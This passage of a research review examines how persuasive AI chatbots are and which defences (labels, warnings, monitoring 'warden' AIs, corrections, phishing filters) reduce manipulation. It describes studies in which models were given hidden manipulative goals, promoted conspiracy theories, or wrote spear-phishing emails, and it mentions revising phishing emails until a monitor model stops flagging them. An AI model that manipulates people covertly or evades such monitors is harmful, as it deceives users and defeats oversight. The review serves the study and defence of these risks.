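Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. This is strong evidence that AI can be more persuasive than expert humans in text. It falls well short of showing that AI can persuade most people on most issues, because about half of the opponents still didn't support the proposal, and participants had little to lose by changing their minds.

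The effect also varies by subject. Scientific American reports that chatbots moved Americans only a couple of points toward Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Smithsonian Magazine reports a shift of roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller experiment on legalizing psychedelics. Most people had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about the presidential candidates.

### Speed, volume and accuracy

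In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Coaching the humans helped much less. The debaters could practice against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which may have been chance. They were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI.

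The researchers think AI is more persuasive than people because it fits more factual claims into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This doesn't prove that making more claims caused the greater persuasion, because the restrictions also changed the speed and length of the replies. The chat platform also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, as a real campaigner could.

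Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Stafford may be right that evidence and argument drive AI persuasion, but this is less reassuring if listeners can't tell whether the evidence is real. At two minutes per claim, checking the 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation would take more than an hour.

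People resist persuasion better when they know something about the subject. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Persuaders argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 35% of the time when a paid human did. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, compared with 55% for quiz takers on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

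Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because people became less willing to accept its wrong answers. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Trust in human persuaders did not fall in this way.

This is some evidence against Michaelian's view that listeners contribute little to keeping communication honest. But the researchers had Claude argue for the wrong answer about half the time, and a careful manipulator would lie less often. Quiz takers could also use their own knowledge to spot Claude's false claims, which is harder when the claim is an unfamiliar statistic about housing policy.

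### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans*, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, about three times as much. However, very little money was at stake.

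An AI's effect on people's opinions is also a poor guide to its effect on their behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and found no correlation between the two effects. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. A company that screens its models only with opinion surveys could therefore miss the one that is best at getting people to act.

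### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. They estimated how much each of several changes added to the models' persuasiveness.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 pp |
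| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 pp |
| Choosing the best of 12 or more replies, open models | 2.32 pp |
| Choosing the best of 12 or more replies, commercial models | 0.63 pp |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 pp |
| Personalization | 0.43 pp |

Scaling up models makes them more persuasive, but slowly. If the trend continued, adding 10 points through scale alone would take roughly two million times as much computing power. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, can do more at much lower cost. The two versions of GPT-4o apparently differed only in post-training, and the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

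The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which draft reply would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Restricting the largest commercial models would therefore not be enough to keep persuasive AI from manipulators. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

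The changes that increased persuasion usually reduced accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive. But that test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

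Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift attitudes by 15.9 points. The newer models in *AI out-persuades expert humans* shifted them by an average of 13.9 points. The studies used different issues and control groups, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of a large increase in persuasiveness over a year.

How persuasive a model is may depend as much on its developer's choices as on when it was released. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

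### How much personalization adds

Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models information about each person made them at most 1 point more persuasive, although many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting such information. They tried several ways of providing it, and it included the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases age, gender and political affiliation.

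Some other studies find larger effects. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than generic ones, including on how much people were willing to pay or donate. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites an 81.7% advantage over human debaters for GPT-4 when it had personal information, but that figure includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without the information. The same paper notes that political advertisements matched to personality had only small effects on individuals.

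*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results may conflict because studies personalize in different ways. Direct evidence was also scarce until recently. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalization.

I think the small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found is weaker evidence about personalization than it seems, because the experiment measured only what a profile added to a conversation. Even without a profile, a chatbot can ask what someone thinks and answer her objections, which is the advantage Mercier expected AI to have. Conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, although they also contained far more text. But *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which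 neither customized messages nor conversations did better than a single basic argument.

None of this research tested an AI that had talked with someone for months. An AI could learn much more about a person from thousands of private messages than from a few demographic facts.

### Manipulative tactics

In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring manipulation itself. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

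In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic under the first set of instructions and 8.8% under the second. Both versions changed people's beliefs more often than static cards did, and both got more people to agree to sign a petition. Despite the gap in manipulative tactics, the two versions did not differ significantly in either effect.

The model was less successful when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more successful when it disparaged other groups or raised doubts about the person's surroundings. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because the model may, for example, have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting.

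Outside public policy, manipulative instructions did make people more likely to strengthen an existing view about an investment and to reverse their preference between two health supplements. AI had its largest effects overall on investment choices and its smallest on health, where the cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive. Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to act on the health and policy conversations, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

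### Arguing back less with an AI

People's beliefs about AI may also make them resist it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

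Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind but think an AI's mind can't be changed, so they don't bother to argue with it and don't remind themselves of the reasons for their own view. AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, asked them to try to persuade it, or gave them a message they couldn't reply to.

If this holds more widely, telling people that they are talking to an AI could lower their resistance, and encouraging them to argue back might restore it. But people can easily give way on when to exercise, and studies of other subjects have found less of an effect. PsyPost reports that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognized their partner as an AI. Researchers writing in Tech Policy Press say they tested ChatGPT and found little evidence that it persuades people because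 it is an AI.

A University of Michigan study of 482 adults, described in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, found that people didn't become significantly less confident about a personal dilemma when a chatbot disagreed with them. This doesn't contradict Tomaino, because participants saw a single AI response rather than having a conversation.

### How quickly the effects fade

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a survey of 2,782 people after a median of ten months. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate follow-up after about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect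 on new donations.

If 60% of the effect disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. Together, the two studies suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer. However, the estimate of 1.9 points is uncertain, and the true effect could plausibly be as low as 0.4 points.

Some changes in belief may last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their evidence with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% and was still reduced two months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that moral judgments had still shifted after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

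Political persuasion does less damage when its effects fade, unless the conversation takes place just before an election. Fading gives little protection against fraud, because a scammer only needs to be believed until the victim sends the money.

### What paid text conversations leave out

Participants in the 2025 study could have left after two exchanges without losing any money, but they stayed for seven on average, so payment alone doesn't explain why they kept talking to the AI. Still, they had already agreed to join a study, and other people might never start such a conversation.

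Most of the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A friend who knows someone well might be more persuasive than an AI, and so might a salesperson who can meet customers face to face. But a companion chatbot that someone has confided in for a year could be more persuasive than any AI in these experiments.

Results from single conversations may also understate the effect of repeated ones. In an invented example, someone talks to a persuasive AI once a month, each conversation moves her 13 points, and 60% of the accumulated shift fades before the next one. The shift would level off at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before. But later conversations may be less persuasive than the first, as Claude's were in the quiz. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations for studying how such effects develop.

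## Experiments on defenses against AI persuaders

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants had no help in resisting the AI. Researchers have recently begun giving some participants a defense, such as a warning or a second AI, and measuring how much of the persuader's effect remains (the residual effect).

A good defense also has to leave honest persuasion mostly intact. Testing this requires an honest persuader as well as a manipulative one, and most of these experiments don't include an honest persuader.

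### Labels and warnings

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Labeling an AI does little to reduce its persuasiveness.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels on written text. They had GPT-4o write arguments for four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and showed one to each of 1,601 Americans. They told some people that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and the true difference is probably less than 2 points either way. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label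 believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same for conversations, but also found a disclosure that works. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that was instructed to argue for one of 60 policies, persuade with facts, and hide its goal. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

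Support rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the label, and 6.3 points when people also saw the instructions. The chatbot was identical in all three groups, so seeing the instructions must have caused the smaller rise.

Labels and warnings can have such different effects partly because people learn different things from them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the label added almost nothing because at least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. But a lack of new information can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the label made no difference even though it was news to many readers. Only 31% of the people who saw unlabeled text thought an AI had written it.

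A more general explanation is that knowing who wrote an argument doesn't help people much in judging whether it is one-sided, since an AI can write either a fair summary or a sales pitch. But people who learn that the AI is meant to change their minds have a reason to look for what it left out. The people who saw the chatbot's instructions did report arguing back more. This fits Tomaino's finding that people change their minds more when they don't bother to argue with an AI.

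A short, general warning may help people resist AI persuasion even if they don't know which side the chatbot will take. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that tried to change their views. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. Across two experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 59%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take gave no detectable extra protection.

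The reduction looks smaller in points. Without a warning, attitudes moved by about 8.4 points on average, so one might expect a 48% cut to be about 4 points, but the pooled reduction was about 2. The shifts without a warning varied widely between topics and studies, so averaging percentages gives a different result from averaging points. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The warning reduced trust in generative AI by 0.8 points out of 100, which may have been due to chance. Such a small drop is encouraging, but people could keep trusting AI in general while becoming less open to a particular honest argument. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also weakens helpful persuasion, such as an AI correcting a false belief about vaccines, and they call for research on this.

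People who saw the chatbot's instructions found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. A health agency that disclosed its aims might face the same reaction, while a fraudster could lie about his aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

A general warning doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty, because a school or a phone maker could provide it. But if the same warning appears before every conversation, it can't help people tell an honest chatbot from a manipulative one. People may also start ignoring it over time, which these experiments couldn't detect because they tested only a single conversation.

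### A second AI that watches the conversation

A warden can do better than a general warning if it flags manipulation and stays silent during honest conversations. In *LLM Wardens*, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser. They chose a job candidate, a business plan and an investment fund, and decided which files a coding assistant could access. In two of these decisions, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee.

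These advisers got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time when a warden sent the participant private notes. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points for files, funds and business plans, but only 19 points for hiring, which may have been chance.

The experiment also included honest advisers. With these advisers, people who had a warden made the right choice 8.6 points less often than people without one. In the hiring task, the warden mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated some honest advice about expected returns as manipulative. Some other mistakes did little harm. For example, people who refused to give an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it the files it needed.

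Whether a warden is worth this cost depends on how many advisers are dishonest, just as the best choice for a reed warbler depends on how many nests contain a cuckoo's egg. The warden prevents 35 bad decisions in 100 conversations with dishonest advisers and causes 8.6 in 100 conversations with honest ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and a share p of advisers is dishonest, the warden does more good than harm when

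35 × p > 8.6 × (1 − p), or p > about 20%

Half of the advisers in the experiment were dishonest, which is probably far more than most people encounter. But if falling for manipulation does ten times as much damage as rejecting good advice, the threshold share of dishonest advisers drops to about 2.4%. Wardens of this quality therefore make more sense for making large investments than for choosing a restaurant.

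The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios, with AI models playing the people under attack. Wardens reduced the adversaries' success from 34.7% to 12.3%, but they also reduced the success of honest advisers by 14.8 points. The simulations tested wardens of different strengths:

| Warden | Adversary's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (as capable as the target) | 13.5% |
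| Medium | 12.8% |
| Strong (as capable as the adversary) | 10.8% |

The weak wardens provided 21 points of protection, compared with 24 for the strong ones. This small gap matters for scaling because in LeCun's hopeful forecast, each person's assistant is at least as smart as the persuader. If defenders needed AI as capable as the persuader's, anyone with a better model than the public's could get past their defenses. A weaker warden may be enough because noticing pressure or a suspicious request is easier than writing a persuasive message. Small models are also cheaper to run, so more people could afford constant protection.

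However, this result comes from simulated targets, which followed the wardens' advice much more closely than people did. Their decisions were also too uniform for any one model to predict human behavior well. Their compliance is a particular problem when comparing wardens, because if a target obeys almost any warning, a clumsy one works nearly as well as a convincing one. The simulations may therefore hide an advantage that strong wardens would have with people.

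The human experiment gives some independent support, because its warden (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was weaker than its adversary (Gemini 3 Flash). But those models are only one generation apart. Neither the experiment nor the simulations can show whether a weak warden would recognize the tactics of a far more capable persuader. The adversaries also had no instructions to get around a warden.

In the simulations, the adversaries' success rate was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concerns than when it could only signal a risk. If this holds for people, a warden will have to be good at explaining manipulation as well as detecting it. Instructing the simulated targets to be skeptical also worked fairly well, although several wardens did better.

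### When and how to interrupt

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) compared several ways to warn people about manipulation. In the study, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten fixed points. For example, it flattered them, or described one hotel warmly and the alternative in a single flat sentence.

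Some participants first read a briefing about manipulative tactics, and some of these also practiced writing a manipulative message, a form of inoculation. Others saw an animated dog that barked when a classifier (software that sorts messages into categories) detected manipulation. Depending on their group, they could dismiss the alert or had to type a reply before continuing. Each group had 30 people.

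| Defense | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a reply | 63.0% |

The chatbot favored a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings. Half of the people with no defense chose it, compared with 13% of those with the dismissable alert, the only defense that made a statistically significant difference.

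The researchers predicted that an alert requiring a reply would work best, because it would make people stop and think. They suggest that typing a reply may take attention away from examining the chatbot's message. But the groups were so small that the difference between the two kinds of alert may be due to chance. The briefings may also have helped, since their results came close to statistical significance.

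People resisted more with the dismissible alert even though they didn't notice more manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of people never flagged a manipulative message, and those who saw alerts didn't report being more aware of manipulation afterwards. A test that measures only whether people can spot manipulation could therefore miss a defense that works.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a monitor like this is a second layer of persuasion, which a company could use to steer people toward its own products. They want independent audits, and they want the software to run on the user's device so that nobody else can collect the conversations.

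The classifier also raised many false alarms. For people with the dismissable alert, it flagged on average nearly nine of the ten scripted manipulations and about four other messages, so nearly a third of its alerts were false. The researchers don't report whether these false alarms led people to reject good suggestions.

Better information about the manipulator's tactics might make alerts much more effective. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice while it secretly pushed them toward a harmful goal, such as taking big risks with their money. After the AI's third reply, about half began using a display called DISARM, which flagged manipulative replies. People could open each flag to see the manipulative wording highlighted, an explanation of the tactic and the AI's possible motive. Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the AI's goal without DISARM and 3.3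 points with it, a reduction of 78%.

However, DISARM didn't have to detect the manipulation, because the researchers gave it access to the manipulator's plan, which a real manipulator wouldn't share. When the researchers asked another AI model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance would predict. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% reduction is therefore better evidence that accurate warnings help people than that current software can produce such warnings.

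The classifier in the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues probably did better because it looked for only five kinds of behavior, which the chatbot had instructions to display at set points. DISARM covered 17 tactics, and its designers had deliberately made the AI subtle. Software that catches obvious manipulation may therefore miss the kind that people most need help spotting.

The DISARM experiment had no honest adviser, so it can't show whether the display would also put people off good advice. Its designers also raise the concern of a "protective honeypot", where people who see a tool pointing out each trick may feel safe enough to keep talking to the manipulator.

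If DISARM reduces the effect of each conversation by 78% but people hold five times as many conversations, the total effect would be 5 × 22% = 110% of what it was without the tool. This assumes the effects add up, which they may not. The experiment couldn't test this concern, because participants had to send at least seven messages and couldn't leave early. The designers suggest that such tools should also help people end the conversation or consult another source.

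### Corrections and whether truth has an advantage

If a defense fails, someone may still be able to correct any false belief that results. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false, so arguing for one usually meant misleading the participant.

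| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

On average, the AI was no more persuasive when it argued against the theories than when it argued for them, unless it was told to be accurate. If truth had a natural advantage, the arguments against the theories should have been more persuasive. Truth did have one advantage in the first experiment, in that 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But people who heard the case for the theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and the AI as more collaborative.

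The standard model's safeguards did little to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories, which it tried to do in 97% of conversations. Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments worked much better. The instruction reduced the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than 60%, while its ability to debunk them stayed about the same. However, this comparison is between separately recruited groups, so it is less reliable than a comparison within one experiment. Few other defenses have been shown to reduce manipulation while leaving honest persuasion mostly intact.

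Truth gained this advantage because the AI made fewer false claims, not because people became better at rejecting them. The advantage therefore depends on whoever controls the AI, and a manipulator can leave out the instruction to be accurate. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, but this protects people only if manipulators can't get an equally persuasive model that will promote them. Even the AI instructed to be accurate increased belief by 4.6 points, perhaps partly because selected true facts can also mislead.

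Corrections worked well. After the AI with its safeguards removed argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. With the standard model, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

Those conditions were unusually favorable because the correction came immediately and addressed the falsehoods people had just heard. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never learn that they need a correction. The correction may also have left some of the false belief in place. In the first experiment, people who heard only arguments against their theory ended 12.1 points below where they started, about twice as far as those whom the AI first misled and then corrected. The comparison is rough because the conversations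 also differed in other ways.

Truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to share. When Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, arguments against the conspiracy theories made the posts considerably better, while arguments for them had little effect. If people behave the same way on real social media, false beliefs may spread less from person to person than the changes in belief suggest. That would slow a manipulator who relies on targets to pass the message on, but it wouldn't slow one who can use a chatbot to persuade each target directly.

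## Trials in which attackers adapt to the defense

A manipulator whose messages stop working will usually try different ones. An adaptive attacker learns what the defense is and changes tactics to get around it. Defenses often look stronger in tests than in use because the tests leave out adaptive attackers.

Suppose scammers send 20 different text messages equally often, and a filter recognizes 19 of them. In a test on last month's messages, the filter catches 95%. But the scammers notice that only one message still brings in replies, so they stop sending the others, and the unchanged filter now catches nothing.

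The filter's developers will eventually block that message too, and the scammers will write another. If the developers take D days to block a new message and the scammers take A days to replace a blocked one, the share of scam messages that get through is

D / (D + A)

If the developers take nine days to react and the scammers take one, 90% of scam messages get through. If the developers take an hour and the scammers still take a day, 4% do. You can't distinguish these two filters by testing them on old messages, because that doesn't measure how fast either side reacts.

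In machine learning security research, defenses that did well against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

A defense can still reduce harm after attackers adapt to it. Suppose the only kind of scam message that gets past a filter fools half as many people as the other kinds did. Once scammers send only that kind, the filter no longer catches anything, but it has still roughly halved their success. How well a defense holds up therefore depends on how effective the attacker's next-best tactic is and how quickly the attacker finds it.

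### Phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks. Employers can record every click, so researchers have tested this defense on thousands of people doing their normal jobs.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Employees received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The hospital system randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

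Trained employees were 1.7 percentage points less likely to click than untrained ones, a reduction of about a tenth. The table shows the results for five of the ten emails, with the four training groups averaged together.

| Subject of the email | Untrained employees who clicked | Trained employees who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
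| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Trained employees were about 27 times as likely to click on the vacation email as on the login email. The trial used a fixed schedule of emails, but these figures suggest that a real attacker could gain a lot by trying several and keeping the most effective one. Even if training had stopped everyone from clicking on the vacation email, an attacker could have switched to the dress code email and still fooled 27% of trained employees.

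Repeated attempts also fool more people. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eighth.

The training did so little partly because few people read it. Employees closed the page immediately in more than a third of training sessions and finished only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on later phishing emails than people who were offered one and didn't finish it, although those who finish such lessons may be more careful anyway. So the trial is strong evidence that this training does little as employers use it, but weaker evidence that people can't learn to spot phishing.

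Other large trials have been no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training didn't make them more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible. A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), warns that training can make employees overconfident. In *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) also found training ineffective at an American financial technology company.

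Training may also work differently on people who are already susceptible. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 campaigns of fake emails at a university with 19,341 employees. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't clicked. The researchers attribute much of this gap to lasting differences between people, which fits the idea that a few are much easier to fool than the rest. But they estimate that clicking and then seeing the advice page made the same person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time. The increase was larger when the next email used similar cues, so an attacker who has fooled someone once may benefit from using similar cues again.

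The increase largely disappeared when the advice page used emotional framing or clearly told people to report suspicious emails.

### Phishing emails written by AI

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. Attackers used to have to research each target by hand, which limited how many people they could approach. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had an AI system do both the research and the writing. Its profiles of the targets were accurate 88% of the time. The 101 participants were split into groups of about 25. Of those sent the AI's emails, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% in the control group. The groups were too small to show that the AI and the experts were equally good, but both beat the control emails by a margin too large to dismiss.

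A much larger trial found lower click rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, emailed about 7,700 addresses at a university. For the personalized AI emails, a program searched the web for each address, and AI models summarized the results and wrote a message based on them.

| Type of email | Number sent | Share who clicked |
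|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Personalized, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized, written by a human | 100 | 24.2% |

Humans wrote the most effective emails, but they needed nearly 12 hours to write 100, or about half an hour per click. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. An attacker targeting one particular person might still write the email himself, but one who can use anybody's password would choose AI.

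These results probably understate what AI can do. The researchers used small models that run on a single graphics processor, and they sent everyone training materials beforehand. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, predicts higher click rates with stronger models and people who haven't been warned.

In two earlier exercises at the university, both in 2024, generic phishing emails fooled 5.3% and 7.0% of staff. The drop to about 4% may mean that staff had become better at spotting these emails, although vacations and unused accounts could also explain it. If staff did improve, attackers could benefit from changing tactics, since they can now cheaply replace generic emails with other kinds.

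Personalization seems to help much more in phishing than in political persuasion, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added less than half a point. *LLM Wardens* found no detectable advantage from giving the manipulative advisers a personality profile of each person. I suspect personalization helps more in phishing because personal details make the sender look like someone who knows the recipient, whereas in a debate they only help the persuader choose among arguments. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested AI-generated emails based on people's social media posts. Participants, who had moderate knowledge of phishing, found the more personalized emails less suspicious, and they found the AI emails less suspicious overall than real phishing emails.

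More information about a target doesn't always help the attacker, though. In the university trial, the people with the most information online were the least likely to click. The models turned long profiles into vaguer emails that kept fewer of the details. This may be a weakness of small models that better ones won't share.

### Why spam filters have largely held

Email spam is the best example of defenders mostly keeping up with adaptive attackers for decades. In the 1990s, administrators shared lists of computers that sent spam, and simple filters looked for suspicious phrases. Spammers responded by sending from hijacked computers and rewording their messages. In the early 2000s, filters that learn from examples became common, which made rewording less useful.

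Suppose the word "mortgage" appears in 10% of spam and 0.5% of wanted email. If half of all email is spam, an email containing it is about 95% likely to be spam. A spammer who writes "m0rtgage" gets past the filter at first. But once users have reported some of these emails, the filter treats the misspelling as stronger evidence of spam than the original word, because almost nobody else spells it that way.

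Spammers also padded their messages with innocent text and hid words inside images. Email providers came to rely less on wording and more on things harder to change, such as the past behavior of the sending computer and the websites a message links to. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to prove that their emails come from the domain they display.

By most estimates, spam still makes up close to half of all email, but people see little of it. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, although it can count only the attacks it learns about.

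Defenders kept up with spammers mainly because they could react faster. A large provider controls the filter for hundreds of millions of inboxes, so it can update them all at once without training any users. Users who press the "report spam" button show it within minutes what it missed, and the volume of email gives it plenty of examples to learn from. Spammers can't easily avoid supplying those examples, because they earn so little per message that they have to send millions. If a provider recognizes a message after the first 1,000 of a million deliveries, it can block the other 99.9%.

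Targeted phishing weakens this advantage because few people receive similar emails. The university's commercial filter flagged 1 of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested. A filter that uses AI might do better. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and raised no false alarms. But that set of emails was fixed, and attackers can revise theirs. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier system in which one model revised phishing emails until a second model no longer flagged them as suspicious.

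An attacker who varies the wording may still reuse other details. In the university trial, the senders' names would have been enough to identify the campaign once somebody had noticed it. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports quickly exposed new phishing campaigns at one company, that the reports took an acceptable amount of work to handle, and that employees kept reporting over long periods. Training had not helped these employees, so people may be more useful for reporting attacks than as the last line of defense.

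Personalization could lead people to report fewer phishing emails, however. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people said they were more likely to click on phishing emails that were more personalized, and those who wouldn't click were less likely to say they would report them. These were stated intentions rather than observed behavior. If people behave the same way at work, AI-written phishing will fool more employees, and security teams will learn about it later.

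### Teaching people to recognize tactics

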